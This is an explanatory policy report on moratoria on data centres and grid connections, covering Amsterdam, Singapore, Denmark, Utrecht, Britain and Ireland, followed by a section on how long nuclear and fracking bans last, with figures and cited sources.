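Industry advisers mostly welcome having written rules. DC Byte's *Ireland reopens the grid for data centres* (2026) credits the policy with ending "four years of ambiguity". The advisers' complaints are about details. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules*, for example, questions why a wind or solar project that has not yet found a buyer should not count as new just because it got its grid connection through an earlier process.

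It is too early to judge the policy by the number of approvals. EirGrid published its application process on 20 May 2026, seven weeks after the CRU's deadline. A company that applied that day, with all its generators already approved, could expect an offer in early January 2027. EirGrid also warns that anyone who applies before the court rules does so at their own risk, which gives lenders a reason to wait.

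Less electricity is directly at stake in the case than either side implies. If EirGrid found room for the full 300 MW in the west, data centres there would use at most about 2,600 GWh a year, and probably not before the mid-2030s. EirGrid forecasts that data centres with existing contracts will use about 5,200 GWh more in 2034 than in 2025. The 80% rule does not apply to those data centres, so a victory for the environmental groups would not affect that growth.

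The groups' case is stronger for the longer term. The government's action plan for large energy users, published in January 2026, proposes "Green Energy Parks" on sites that the state would prepare in advance, and EirGrid expects the lines for offshore wind on the south coast to open up more capacity. If the same rules applied to half of the 6 GW that companies say they want to build, the six-year allowance would cover about 26,000 GWh a year, or 80% of the electricity that Ireland used in 2025.

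## What happened after Amsterdam and Singapore paused new data centres?

Amsterdam, neighbouring Haarlemmermeer and Singapore all paused new data centres in 2019, and each planned to let the industry grow again under better rules. All three then allotted a limited amount of power to new data centres. Amsterdam has since withdrawn its allotment and refuses nearly all new sites, while Singapore has awarded about 280 MW in two competitions. Companies built many data centres elsewhere in the meantime, but only partly because of the pauses.

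### How two Dutch councils froze building overnight

On 11 July 2019 the councils of Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, which includes Schiphol airport, each took a "preparatory decision", a step Dutch councils take when they start writing a new zoning plan. Until the plan is ready, officials must shelve new applications for building permits, and owners may not convert land or buildings to the restricted use. Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's notice, *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019), put data centres "on hold" for one year from the next day and allowed no objection or appeal.

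The councils gave no warning, and probably could not have, because a month's notice would have let developers file applications that the councils had to approve. Dutch zoning plans usually allow data centres in ordinary business parks, where a council may not refuse a permit for a building that meets the rules, according to *Increasing control of data centre locations*, by the law firm Stibbe.

The data centre industry around Amsterdam had been growing by 10 to 15% a year for seven years, the trade publication DCD reported, and the councils had no means of controlling it. The freeze spared projects already under way or pending. The Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade body, pointed out in *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019) that developers could still build in nearby towns such as Haarlem, Almere and Diemen.

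### Power budgets larger than the demand

In 2020 both municipalities replaced the freeze with designated areas and a power budget.

| | Amsterdam | Haarlemmermeer |
|---|---|---|
| Designated areas | Amstel III, the port, Schinkelkwartier, Science Park | Polanenpark, Schiphol-Rijk, Schiphol Trade Park, Corneliahoeve |
| Power budget to 2030 | 670 MVA | 750 MVA |
| Average growth per year | 67 MVA | 70 MVA |
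| Limit written into a zoning plan | 2025 | By 2021 |

Stibbe gives Haarlemmermeer's limit as 550 MVA on top of projects that had already applied, so those projects presumably account for the other 200 MVA. Sites below 5 MVA outside the designated areas did not count towards the budgets. New data centres also had to be efficient enough that at least 1 of every 1.2 units of electricity they used reached the computers.

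Amsterdam's budget was far larger than the industry's recent growth. Data centres' contracted power in the city rose from 60 MW in 2010 to 150 MW in 2024, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2026). That is about 6 MW a year, while the budget allowed 67 MVA a year. The comparison is loose because the budget counts the size of the physical connection, and companies often contract for less. The contracted figures also come from the local network company, Liander, and may omit sites connected directly to the national high-voltage grid. Even so, the gap is about tenfold, so the budget is unlikely to have stopped any projects.

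Amsterdam's rules were also hard to enforce. The freeze expired on 31 July 2020, and the council did not adopt the new policy until 17 December. The council then left the policy out of its zoning plans, so a developer whose project fitted the old zoning could go ahead unless the city owned the land and could set terms in the lease.

Even so, the city reported no new building plans under the policy beyond the projects it already knew of, based on answers given to the council in 2022. The city had itself discouraged new plans. It expected the known projects to meet demand until at least 2025 and refused to cooperate with any new project due to open before then.

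### From a budget to "no, unless"

In October 2023 TenneT, the national grid operator, announced that the high-voltage grid in Amsterdam's province was full. That November the council again paused new data centres, and this time it also paused expansions of existing sites. The city's draft policy cut the power budget for data centres from 670 to 350 MVA. The final version, adopted by the council in June 2025, leaves no room for growth. The accompanying zoning plan made the policy enforceable, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Gewijzigde vaststelling paraplubestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam* (2025).

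Amsterdam now has a "no, unless" policy on new data centres. The ban covers sites with more than 2,000 square metres of floor space and a connection above 5 MVA. In the four designated areas, a project can proceed only if its developer applied or opened preliminary talks before 28 December 2023.

Gemeente Amsterdam calculated that limiting data centres would spare it from building three substations on about 21,000 square metres of land, which it would rather use for purposes such as housing. Large customers can't get new grid connections there until about 2032, so the ban and the full grid stop many of the same projects. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported that the city's executive wants to keep new data centres out until 2035. In June 2025, nearby Zaanstad adopted its own freeze with the same size threshold (Gemeente Zaanstad, 2025).

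### The national halt, and the project that it missed

In a separate measure on 16 February 2022, Hugo de Jonge, the Dutch housing and planning minister, froze new hyperscale data centres for nine months. *Voorbereidingsbesluit hyperscale datacenters* (2022), his order, covered sites of more than 10 hectares that draw 70 MW or more. It exempted two northern municipalities, Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland, which already had hyperscale data centres. National policy favoured them because they had more renewable power and room.

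The rules were not ready after nine months, so De Jonge renewed the halt in November 2022 and again in August 2023. A permanent rule replaced it on 1 January 2024. *Besluit van 20 december 2023, houdende wijziging van Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (Staatsblad, 2023) bans new hyperscale sites everywhere except in parts of the same two municipalities, and it exempts sites that already existed or had permits. De Jonge had told parliament that officials would process applications shelved during the halt once it ended, but officials must refuse them under the permanent rule.

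A site counts as hyperscale only if it exceeds both thresholds, so a compact site can use a lot of electricity and still avoid the national ban. The government chose 70 MW because sites of about that size connect directly to the high-voltage grid, and 10 hectares because a single-storey site drawing 70 MW covers about that much ground. With the same power use per hectare of floor space, a two-storey site covering 9 hectares would draw about 126 MW and be exempt. The government accepts this, arguing that compact sites fit more easily into the landscape. This reasoning addresses the concern about land but doesn't address the concern about electricity. Provinces and municipalities can still refuse such a site.

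The halt did not cover the most controversial Dutch project, a 200 MW data centre that Meta, Facebook's parent company, planned at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. It would have been the largest in the country. On the day of the order, the Minister voor Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening (2022) told parliament that the order had no consequences for Zeewolde. It required officials to shelve applications filed after it took effect, and the local council had already adopted a zoning plan for the project by then.

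The government could in theory have annulled that plan as contrary to the public interest. It concluded that it lacked the grounds because no clear national policy had existed when the council voted, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2022), which records the government's answers to the Senate.

However, Meta still needed to buy 80 hectares of farmland from the state, as Grinwis reminded the lower house in *Motie van het lid Grinwis* (2021). Both houses of parliament passed motions against the project, and its opponents won the local elections in Zeewolde. In March 2022 Meta suspended its plans barely 15 minutes after a majority in the lower house came out against them, Computable reported. That June, De Jonge announced that the state could not sell the land, because of an independent assessment of whether the municipality's plan met the conditions of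 sale. By December Meta had given up on the site.

De Jonge's February assurance was not quite right. In June, he told parliament that the state's lawyer had since advised that the order's ban on changing land use did block the plots until mid-November. But Meta withdrew because of the politics and the land, which shows that a government that owns part of a site can stop a project without a moratorium.

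### Singapore's unwritten pause

Singapore's government is the country's largest landlord, so it could stop new data centres without passing a law. It also does not seem to have published an order. According to EDB, the state's economic development agency, the government "informed the industry of a temporary pause" in 2019 and began a review. Companies therefore had no end date to plan around and no text to challenge in court. DCD's *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial* notes that facilities that already had authorisation could still be built.

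Singapore has little land and imports most of its energy. Data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020, according to an analyst quoted in ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres*.

Singapore's government partly lifted the pause in July 2022 by inviting companies to compete for a fixed amount of new capacity. It has held two rounds. The application dates in the table are from EDB (2022), and the results are from EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023) and *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026).

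| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 20 July 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| Awarded | 14 July 2023 | 21 August 2026 |
| Capacity | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |

EDB and the government's media and technology agency chose the winners on overall merit. In the first round, they looked for energy efficiency and lower emissions, better international connections, and a contribution to the wider economy. The winners promised liquid cooling, more submarine cable capacity, computing for AI, and investment in Singapore beyond the data centres.

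The second round had stricter energy rules. Winners must run at least half their capacity on green sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels on the buildings. They must also build on Jurong Island, where a state agency is developing a low-carbon data-centre park.

Singapore has awarded new capacity slowly. In July 2023 EDB aimed to allocate more within 12 to 18 months, but the second award took 37 months, and the agencies will not consider a third round until 2028. Singapore has awarded 280 MW in total, or about 40 MW a year since the pause began. That total is less than 6% of the capacity planned for a single data centre in Louisiana.

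### Did Amsterdam's data centres go elsewhere?

Amsterdam added 62 MW of data-centre capacity in 2023, the least of Europe's five main markets, according to CBRE, a property company whose figures DCD reported. London added 82 MW, and Frankfurt, Paris and Dublin each added more than that. Amsterdam added none in the first three months of 2024. Andrew Jay of CBRE said that the 2019 freeze had "really knocked the wind out of Amsterdam's sails" and that the city was about to lose third place to Paris.

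Those figures are poor evidence about the freeze, however, because annual additions mostly come from older contracts and permits. Dublin added more capacity than London in 2023, although EirGrid had stopped offering new connections in Dublin two years earlier. Amsterdam added 51 MW in 2020, when the freeze was in force for more than half the year, and CBRE expected a record 71 MW in 2021, according to the Dutch Data Center Association (2021). The 62 MW added in 2023 is in the same range, so Amsterdam fell behind largely because its rivals were building faster.

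The slowdown is clearer in floor space. Gemeente Amsterdam reproduces the trade body's totals for the whole of the Netherlands, and about 71% of that space is in the Amsterdam region.

| Year | Floor space in the Netherlands (m²) | Increase (m²) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 506,000 | – | – |
| 2019 | 571,000 | 65,000 | 13% |
| 2020 | 650,000 | 79,000 | 14% |
| 2021 | 713,000 | 63,000 | 10% |
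| 2022 | 762,000 | 49,000 | 7% |
| 2023 | 792,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

This is roughly the pattern to expect from a freeze that exempts projects under way. Companies finished the projects they had already started, which made 2020 the biggest year, and then had fewer and fewer left to complete.

But other things changed over the same years. The city was already citing worsening grid congestion in 2021. In 2022 the province limited new data centres to business parks in three municipalities, and the national halt on hyperscale sites began. Demand was also shifting to the largest cloud companies, which Jay said accounted for 85 to 90% of new capacity in any given quarter. These companies tend to want big sites, and Amsterdam has almost no land available. The timing suggests that the 2019 freeze contributed to the slowdown, but the figures don't show how much was due to the freeze and how much to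 these other changes.

The freeze may also have deterred investors who could have built nearby. Edgar van Essen, who runs a local data-centre company, told DCD that Americans who read that Amsterdam was closed moved on, even though the two municipalities made up less than 20% of the market. But according to Haarlemmermeer's notice, those two municipalities had the overwhelming majority of data centres and new applications, which would make the reports of a closure largely accurate.

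Some building moved from Amsterdam to other parts of the Netherlands. In 2021, more than a third of the floor space that companies were planning was outside the Amsterdam region, according to the Dutch Data Center Association. The shift was modest, since about 29% of existing space was already outside the region. The property company JLL's *How government initiatives are impacting data centers* names Berlin, Madrid and Stockholm as places abroad that gained from shortages in the main markets, but gives no figures.

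### How much did Singapore send to Johor and Batam?

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, drew $35 billion of data-centre investment after Singapore's pause, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia's data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026). Malaysia has overtaken Singapore as the region's fastest-growing market, and Johor had 19 operating data centres by November 2026. A researcher at JLL attributes part of the growth in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam to operators who could not build in Singapore.

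An investment total doesn't measure capacity, though, and the pause can't have displaced more than Singapore would otherwise have approved. Singapore's competitions give a rough idea of the unmet demand. Only about one proposal in five won, so if the losing bidders wanted as much power on average as the winners received, Singapore turned away at least 320 MW in the first round and 800 MW in the second. Some companies probably bid both times, and Quebec's experience with miners suggests that many applicants would never have built. But the estimate also leaves out companies that went to Johor without bidding.

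Much of Johor's growth would probably have happened anyway. It has affordable land and is close enough to Singapore to serve customers there. Demand for AI computing also rose sharply after 2022, when Singapore was already accepting applications again. Singapore is short of land and energy, and could not have hosted all of that demand even without a pause.

Johor has begun to ration water, approving 21.3 million litres a day for its operating data centres out of 73.1 million requested, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). Based on that 1.05% figure, granting every request would have taken about 3.6% of the state's treated water. Amsterdam's data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the city's supply. The Star's *Johor data centres turn to recycled water* (2026) reports that officials blamed drought and El Niño for falling reservoir levels, and that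 some data centres are switching to recycled water.

These limits are not a moratorium, but political pressure is growing. The 2026 protests over a data-centre complex in Johor were the first of their kind in Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). That October, a federal minister complained that states sometimes approve projects without considering how much water they have (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026). In November, Johor's chief minister promised not to sacrifice residents' welfare for investment (Berita Harian, *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan*, 2026).

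### Better rules, or just building elsewhere?

A pause is meant to give officials time to write better rules before developers can get projects approved under the old ones. Amsterdam used that time poorly. Stijn Grove, who heads the trade body, told DCD that nothing had really changed in policy since the freeze. Grove has an interest in saying so, but he was largely right. The city already had the efficiency standard, data centres had already clustered in the four areas it designated, and the power budget was too large to constrain them. Haarlemmermeer did better by setting a limit it could enforce.

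Singapore got the most from its pause. It can turn away four in five proposals and keep those that offer the most, and its terms became tougher between the first round and the second. But it needed the pause less than the Dutch did, because its government controls most of the land and developers could not rush in applications that it had to approve. EDB says officials used the pause to consult the industry and its customers, but they could have done that while still approving projects.

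Amsterdam paused new data centres to save land and grid capacity, and it saves both even if a data centre goes to Madrid instead. Singapore justifies its limits partly by its climate commitments, so displacement matters more there. A data centre that moves to Johor no longer counts towards Singapore's emissions, but it still adds to global emissions.

Singapore's government also seems to have wanted some construction to move abroad. EDB praised the first winners for linking their sites with "offshore" data centres that would complement Singapore's own capacity. JLL also recommends keeping critical work in Singapore and putting the rest in overflow sites. This relies on Johor continuing to supply the water and power.

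## What happens when a grid or gas network stops taking new customers?

Energinet, Denmark's national grid operator, stopped signing connection agreements in March 2026. In July the grid operators around the Dutch city of Utrecht stopped connecting even households. These halts applied to almost anyone who needed more electricity, whereas Amsterdam and Singapore had paused only one industry. When operators say that a network is full, they often mean that they have promised all its capacity, which can happen years before customers use it.

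### How a network fills up on paper

Most grid operators have traditionally handled connection requests in the order they arrive. Applying costs little and a place near the front can be worth a great deal, so developers apply before they have land, permits or customers. As the queue gets longer, everyone has more reason to join early. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes developers rushing to apply and notes that some requests are speculative. The Danish Energy Agency's guidance to grid companies, *Vejledning til kollektive elforsyningsvirksomheder om prioritering af nettilslutningsanmodninger*, uses the term "hoarding" for cases where a customer registers a project to claim capacity and then makes no visible progress on it.

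To decide whether it has room for another customer, the operator subtracts the load it has already promised from the load its lines and substations can safely carry. The table shows a made-up substation that can carry 100 MW.

| Customer | Promised (MW) | Highest use so far (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 30 | 22 |
| Half-built data centre | 45 | 18 |
| Homes and shops, with room for growth | 25 | 17 |
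| Total | 100 | 57 |

The operator would have to turn away a bakery that wanted 2 MW, although 43 MW would be idle even if all three customers peaked in the same hour. It can't give the bakery the idle capacity permanently, because the data centre is entitled to its full 45 MW once it installs its servers. In Ireland, data centres use less than half of their contracted power.

The calculation also covers only the busiest hour of the year and usually assumes that no customer will cut back. One analysis that Song and colleagues cite found that the American grid could take another 76 GW, a tenth of its peak demand, if new customers accepted cuts of only about 0.25%.

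### Denmark's three-month pause

Energinet announced a three-month pause on new grid connections on 2 March 2026. About 60 GW of new consumption was waiting for a connection, while Denmark's peak demand is about 7 GW, according to Datacenter Forum's *Energinet Denmark puts temporary pause on new grid connections* (2026). Most of the unexpected growth came from data centres, batteries and plants that turn electricity into hydrogen or other fuels. Much of this demand was probably speculative, but even if developers dropped nine projects out of ten, the rest could nearly double Denmark's peak.

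Energinet's pause exempted projects with signed agreements. For everyone else, it was to last three months or until Energinet had an overview of demand and had taken steps to increase capacity. Energinet promised faster investment decisions, technical measures to get more out of existing lines, and stricter queue management. The trade body for green energy supported the decision, according to doi.dk's *Green Power Denmark on Energinet's break* (2026).

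In late May Energinet said it would sign no agreements until the autumn and that some very large projects might wait five to ten years. By June the pause had affected at least 270 projects and stopped plans for electric lorries, according to press reports summarised in B.T.'s *Regeringen vil prioritere projekter til elnettet med lov* (2026). The pause, prompted largely by data centres and batteries, was therefore also delaying the switch from diesel.

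Energinet used the time to make speculative applications harder. Under Energinet's *Ny model for sagsbehandling af elnettilslutninger* (2026), which it planned to apply from 3 June, a project must pass three checks:

- **Before Energinet studies the request:** the developer shows that it can get the land, that the municipality supports the plan, and how demand will grow over time. It also pays a deposit of 500,000 kroner (about €67,000).
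- **Before detailed planning:** the developer supplies technical drawings, a draft financial guarantee, and a schedule for passing the final check within 12 months.
- **Before signing:** the developer has an approved local plan or equivalent permission.

The deposit is too small to deter a serious speculator. Based on the construction costs that Song and colleagues list, a 100 MW data centre in a large European market costs at least $1 billion, so the deposit is less than 0.01% of that cost. Energinet also refunds any unspent part of the deposit if the developer cancels. Requiring municipal support deters speculators much more effectively, because a developer can't easily get that support for five sites at once.

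The new rules also changed the order in which Energinet studies requests. It starts with ordinary growth among small customers, then takes projects that fit existing connections, then projects that relieve the grid, such as a factory in an area with more wind power than its lines can carry away. Energinet could make these distinctions on technical grounds, but giving a hospital priority over a data centre because hospitals matter more to society required a new law.

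### Four categories, and no room in two of them

Parliament passed that law on 1 October (Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet, *Bredt flertal har stemt for akutplanen for elnettet*, 2026). From 12 October, Energinet could rank the queue, which was by then 57 GW long (Gelbjerg-Hansen, *Akutplan for elnettet vedtaget*, 2026). The table combines the categories from B.T.'s *Nye datacentre kan ikke få adgang til det pressede danske elnet* (2026) with the amounts from Green's *Batteries and data centres shut out of Danish grid for now* (2026).

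| Category | Applicants | Amount | Answer in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Households, small firms, critical services | About 9 GW | Room for all |
| 2 | Heavy transport, heating, industry, biogas, hydrogen | 8 GW of consumption, 13 GW of production | Room for most |
| 3 | Batteries and other storage | 23 GW together with data centres | No room |
| 4 | Data centres and other very large users | See category 3 | No room |

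Energinet began allocating capacity again on 13 November, according to B.T.'s *Virksomheder kan igen blive tilsluttet det pressede elnet* (2026). The pause was meant to last three months but lasted more than eight. On 30 November Energinet said it could not connect anyone in categories 3 and 4 until it had expanded the grid or found new ways of connecting them. Its acting chief executive, Søren Dupont Kristensen, could not promise any short-term solutions, and Energinet gave no date.

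The exempted data centres, which have a connection or a signed agreement, total 2 GW, more than a quarter of Denmark's peak demand, and the exempted batteries total 1 GW, according to *Energinet slår fast* (Børding, 2026). Another 15 wind and solar projects with on-site batteries got capacity in category 2.

In June the energy minister, Samira Nawa, insisted that the plan was neither a ban nor a "de facto stop" for data centres, according to B.T.'s *Minister om akutplan* (2026). Five months later it amounted to a de facto moratorium on large ones. Unlike the pause in March, it has no target date.

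Consumption in categories 1 and 2 totals 17 GW, more than twice the present peak. Energinet can accept most of it because these customers will connect over several years and won't all use their maximum at the same time. Some of the capacity that data centre developers want is therefore set aside for future heat pumps and electric lorries. Energistyrelsen requires this in its guidance because it considers room for existing customers' ordinary growth part of a grid company's legal duty.

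An unknown number of data centres have responded by exploring connections to the gas network, according to *»Det vil være en katastrofe«* (Martini, 2026), published on the day politicians presented the plan. If they burn gas to generate their own power, this relieves the grid but raises emissions.

### The freeze that reached households in Utrecht

In February 2026 TenneT, the Dutch national grid operator, warned that from the summer it would have no room for new or expanded small-user connections in Flevoland, Gelderland and Utrecht. The government responded in a letter to parliament dated 21 April, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026). The government split the region into five areas and avoided a freeze in four. In the fifth, which covers most of Utrecht province, every new applicant would have to wait.

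Utrecht's stop on new electricity connections was the first complete one in the Netherlands, according to DutchNews.nl's *No new electricity connections in Utrecht due to grid capacity*. Homes and businesses keep their existing connections, but new shops and families that need a larger connection for a heat pump have to join a waiting list.

Dutch grid operators used to protect small customers by reserving capacity for them. A small connection is one of up to three times 80 amps, or about 55 kW. The reserve meant that larger customers waited longer, including hospitals, according to RVO's *Priority during power grid shortage*. On 1 July 2026 operators therefore moved small and large customers onto a single waiting list. The Dutch regulator, the ACM, gives priority in this order:

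1. Customers that free up capacity for others, for example by storing energy.
2. Safety and emergency services, such as the police, defence and emergency healthcare.
3. Basic needs, including housing and education.

In most of Utrecht province, a high priority rank currently makes little difference. The letter says that even public institutions must wait there because no capacity is available. In the other four areas, operators can connect some priority applicants but nobody else.

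The main exemption covers about 35,000 homes in Utrecht province that developers had already registered with the grid operator and would soon start to build. These homes add fairly little demand to the grid. Stedin's *Growing pressure on the electricity grid is now affecting households too* (2026) equates 107 MVA with more than 30,000 new homes, so the exempt homes need about 125 MVA, roughly as much as one large data centre.

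The exemption also delays the effect on housing. Builders can work through the registered projects for some years, but those still looking for land when the freeze began can't count on a connection. The government warns that, without further measures, grid congestion could affect tens of thousands of people looking for homes in the three provinces. It is drafting rules for new homes that use little power at busy times.

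### Britain's paused applications and America's gas shortages

On 29 January 2025, Britain stopped new applicants from joining its grid connection queue, whereas Energinet in Denmark stopped signing agreements with customers who were already waiting. More than 1,700 applications in a year had left Britain's queue with more projects than the country would need even in 2050, according to NESO (2025), which runs Britain's electricity system. NESO wanted a fixed list that it could reorder, moving up projects that were ready and needed for clean power.

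The British pause exempted large industrial and commercial users that connect directly to the transmission network, to support economic growth. A big data centre could therefore still apply in Britain, while in Denmark it would now come last. The British pause, which depended on sorting a list rather than building power lines, has since ended, and projects that are ready to build now get priority, according to Song and colleagues.

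Gas companies have also turned customers away. In the 1970s, American price controls made it unprofitable to produce enough gas for sale across state lines, and utilities in many states refused new connections. In 2019 Con Edison stopped accepting new gas customers in most of Westchester County, north of New York City, because it expected pipeline capacity to fall short on the coldest days. National Grid did the same in Brooklyn, Queens and Long Island after New York State refused a permit for a new pipeline.

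More pipelines alone could not have ended the shortage of the 1970s, because too little gas was entering them. The New York companies had a problem more like Utrecht's, with too little network capacity on a few winter days. However, a new building without gas can usually use oil or electric heating instead, while households can't easily replace electricity.

### Does a pause give time to add capacity?

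A pause on new connections rarely lasts long enough to build more capacity. A data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, according to Song and colleagues, while grid work takes five to ten years. Energinet's eight-month pause was too short to build a major new line. It led to an overview, stricter rules and a law, but the queue was almost as long at the end as at the start. Troels Ranis of the Confederation of Danish Industry told Green that "we can't prioritise our way out" of a grid that is too small.

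The pause increased the pressure on Energinet, which Denmark's state auditor had criticised for building too slowly. Energinet's chairman dismissed the chief executive in August. That may speed up construction, but any effect won't be clear for years.

The Dutch did find capacity quickly, mostly by changing how they calculated it. An independent review concluded that TenneT's model was sound but that its results depended heavily on the assumptions. The government and grid companies changed three of them:

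- They counted the effect of future prices that will encourage people to use power at quieter times.
- They lowered the expected growth in demand, because companies were delaying or cancelling projects.
- They planned for a coldest day averaging −4°C, although there is about a 22% chance in any year of a colder one.

They also split the region so that a bottleneck in one area would not automatically block connections in another, and signed up large users to cut back at peak times. These steps spared four areas from a freeze on new connections. But some of the added capacity comes from accepting more risk, since a day colder than the one they planned for should come about once every four or five years. The government is preparing voluntary agreements to switch off large, non-critical users in an emergency.

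All this took about two months and was finished before the freeze began. The threat of a halt pressed grid companies and officials to check their assumptions, and it has so far achieved more than the halt itself. Denmark could perhaps have done some of this work without stopping new agreements, but Energinet would then have been promising capacity while still working out how much it had.

Flexible customers can free up nearly as much grid capacity as construction adds. Stedin, which runs the local grid in Utrecht, reported in July 2026 that its contracts with flexible customers had grown by 88 MW, to 367 MW. Its enlarged substations had added 107 MVA in six months, less than planned because three others were late. In the province of Zeeland, flexibility helped take 173 companies off the waiting list.

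TenneT and its partners now expect to finish a crucial new substation in Utrecht in 2031 instead of 2033, by adding staff and running procedures in parallel. According to the letter, this may take people away from projects elsewhere in the country. The government scheduled a review for October 2026 to decide how much capacity operators could release in January 2027, and a provincial official was "extremely optimistic" that connections would resume within six months. Any capacity released that soon has to come from flexibility and better forecasts.

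### Is ranking fairer than queueing?

The case for ranking is that an early application is a poor measure of need. A speculator can apply years before a hospital knows it will need a new wing. Nanna Bonde of the Socialist People's Party said that under the old Danish system, global technology companies' data centres risked blocking public transport and district heating. EU law requires operators to treat similar customers alike, but it doesn't require first-come, first-served, and Energistyrelsen's guidance accepts different treatment for objective reasons.

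Data-centre developers object to being judged by the industry they belong to. Henrik Hansen, who heads their Danish trade body, wants Energinet to consider how ready each project is and how much it can help the grid (Gelbjerg-Hansen, *Datacenter-direktør vil være en del af løsningen for hårdt presset elnet*, 2026). He also has a fair complaint about consistency, since Denmark's investment agency spent more than a decade attracting data centres, including those of Apple, Facebook and Google (B.T., *Danmark lokker datacentre til men nu skal nye bagerst i elkøen*, 2026).

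As a compromise, Hansen suggests that a data centre could either take its power in stages or switch to batteries or other backup when the operator cuts its supply at short notice. Marie Münster, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, sees promise in both ideas but doubts that the stages would be long enough, since a data centre doesn't normally take ten years to reach full power. Energinet already offers a lower tariff to customers who accept interruptions, but few have wanted it when they could choose full access instead. A developer whose only alternative is no connection might well accept terms it used to refuse.

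Nawa said in June that data centres that disconnect at busy times could move up the queue. Energinet has not yet made such an offer that most of them can use. The law's supporters have given grid companies a year to develop new types of connection, with a review in 2027.

Battery developers have the stronger objection. Martini (2026) points out in *Batterierne skulle løse problemerne med elnettet* that batteries can store power when it is plentiful and release it when the grid is short, and that experts have repeatedly called them central to solving the capacity problem. The Netherlands gives first priority to customers that free up capacity, while Denmark ranks stand-alone batteries third and has no capacity for them.

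The Dutch and Danish systems conflict less than they seem to. A battery can overload a line if its owner charges it whenever power is cheap, a problem EirGrid also raised in Ireland. The Dutch rule gives priority to projects that relieve the grid, whatever equipment they use. This is the better test, because an operator can apply it through a contract that limits when the battery charges. Denmark has partly accepted this reasoning by admitting batteries that share a site with wind or solar farms.

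Norway's energy minister, Terje Aasland, rejected the idea that politicians should rank industries (Solberg, 2026, *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen*). The Confederation of Danish Industry accepts a temporary ranking but opposes always putting data centres last (Madsen, 2026, *Government proposes emergency plan to prioritise electricity grid access over data centres*). It wants large users to be able to connect directly to nearby wind farms, solar farms and storage. KL (2026), the association of Danish municipalities, warns that changing priorities could upset local planning. A council may now do the planning work that Energinet requires for a project, and the project may still be refused a connection.

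Ranking also leaves early applicants with their largest advantage. The Danish law ranks only projects without an agreement, so a company that signed for a data centre in 2025 and has built nothing keeps its capacity, while a biogas plant without an agreement has to apply for what is left. Gelbjerg-Hansen reports that in parts of northern Jutland and around Esbjerg, existing agreements and ordinary growth already exceed what the approved grid expansions will provide. Energistyrelsen noted that when a large firm closes, its unused connection can have a market value and other companies may try to take it over. The connection then goes to the highest bidder, which may well be a data centre.

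## How long do halts on nuclear power and fracking last?

The pauses on grid connections are too recent to show how long a halt can last, but nuclear moratoria date back to the 1970s, and those on fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock, to 2008. Most of the halts in the table are still in force, including some that governments introduced as temporary.

| Halt | Start | Planned end | Position in early December 2026 |
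|---|---|---|---|
| California, nuclear | 1976 | When a means of waste disposal exists | In force |
| Austria, nuclear | 1978 | None | In force |
| Sweden, nuclear | 1980 | Last reactor closed by 2010 | Reversed; new reactors legal since 2011 |
| Spain, nuclear | 1984 | None | Five unfinished reactors abandoned in 1994 |
| Italy, nuclear | 1987 | None | Parliament has voted for a return |
| Switzerland, nuclear | 1990 | After ten years | Expired in 2000; a later ban is in force |
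| New York, fracking | 2008 | When a review ends | Permanent ban |
| France, fracking | 2011 | None | In force |
| England, fracking | 2019 | When new evidence appears | In force, after a five-week gap in 2022 |

### California's unmet condition

Spent nuclear fuel stays radioactive for many thousands of years. A country can bury it permanently or reprocess it to recover usable uranium and plutonium. American plants can do neither, so they store the fuel on site (California Energy Commission, *Nuclear Power Reactors in California*, 2020).

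California's legislature passed its moratorium in 1976, days before voters rejected a stricter measure by about two to one. The statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, sets two conditions for approving a new reactor. The state's energy commission must find that the federal government has approved a demonstrated technology for disposing of the waste, and it must then report this finding to the legislature, where either house can reject it by a majority vote. A companion section, in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code*, lets the commission process applications in the meantime but not grant a certificate, so a developer could spend years on an application without being allowed to build anything permanent.

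Congress promised in 1982 that the federal government would start collecting spent fuel by 1998, and in 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration dropped it. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that there is still no permanent storage site. Only federal officials could meet the condition for ending California's moratorium, and they had little reason to hurry for the state's sake.

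The condition also meant that supporters of nuclear power needed a majority to repeal the moratorium. If it had expired every year, opponents would have needed a new majority each year to renew it. Wisconsin repealed a similar law in 2016 and West Virginia did so in 2022, although the country still had nowhere to dispose of the waste. The lack of a disposal site therefore can't fully explain why California's halt has lasted 50 years.

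California's moratorium law, which the US Supreme Court upheld on economic grounds, exempted four reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. All four opened in the 1980s, so the state's nuclear capacity grew by more than 4 GW after the moratorium began. San Onofre closed in 2013 because of the cost of a faulty steam generator replacement. Diablo Canyon produced more than 8% of the state's electricity in 2025 and may run until at least 2030.

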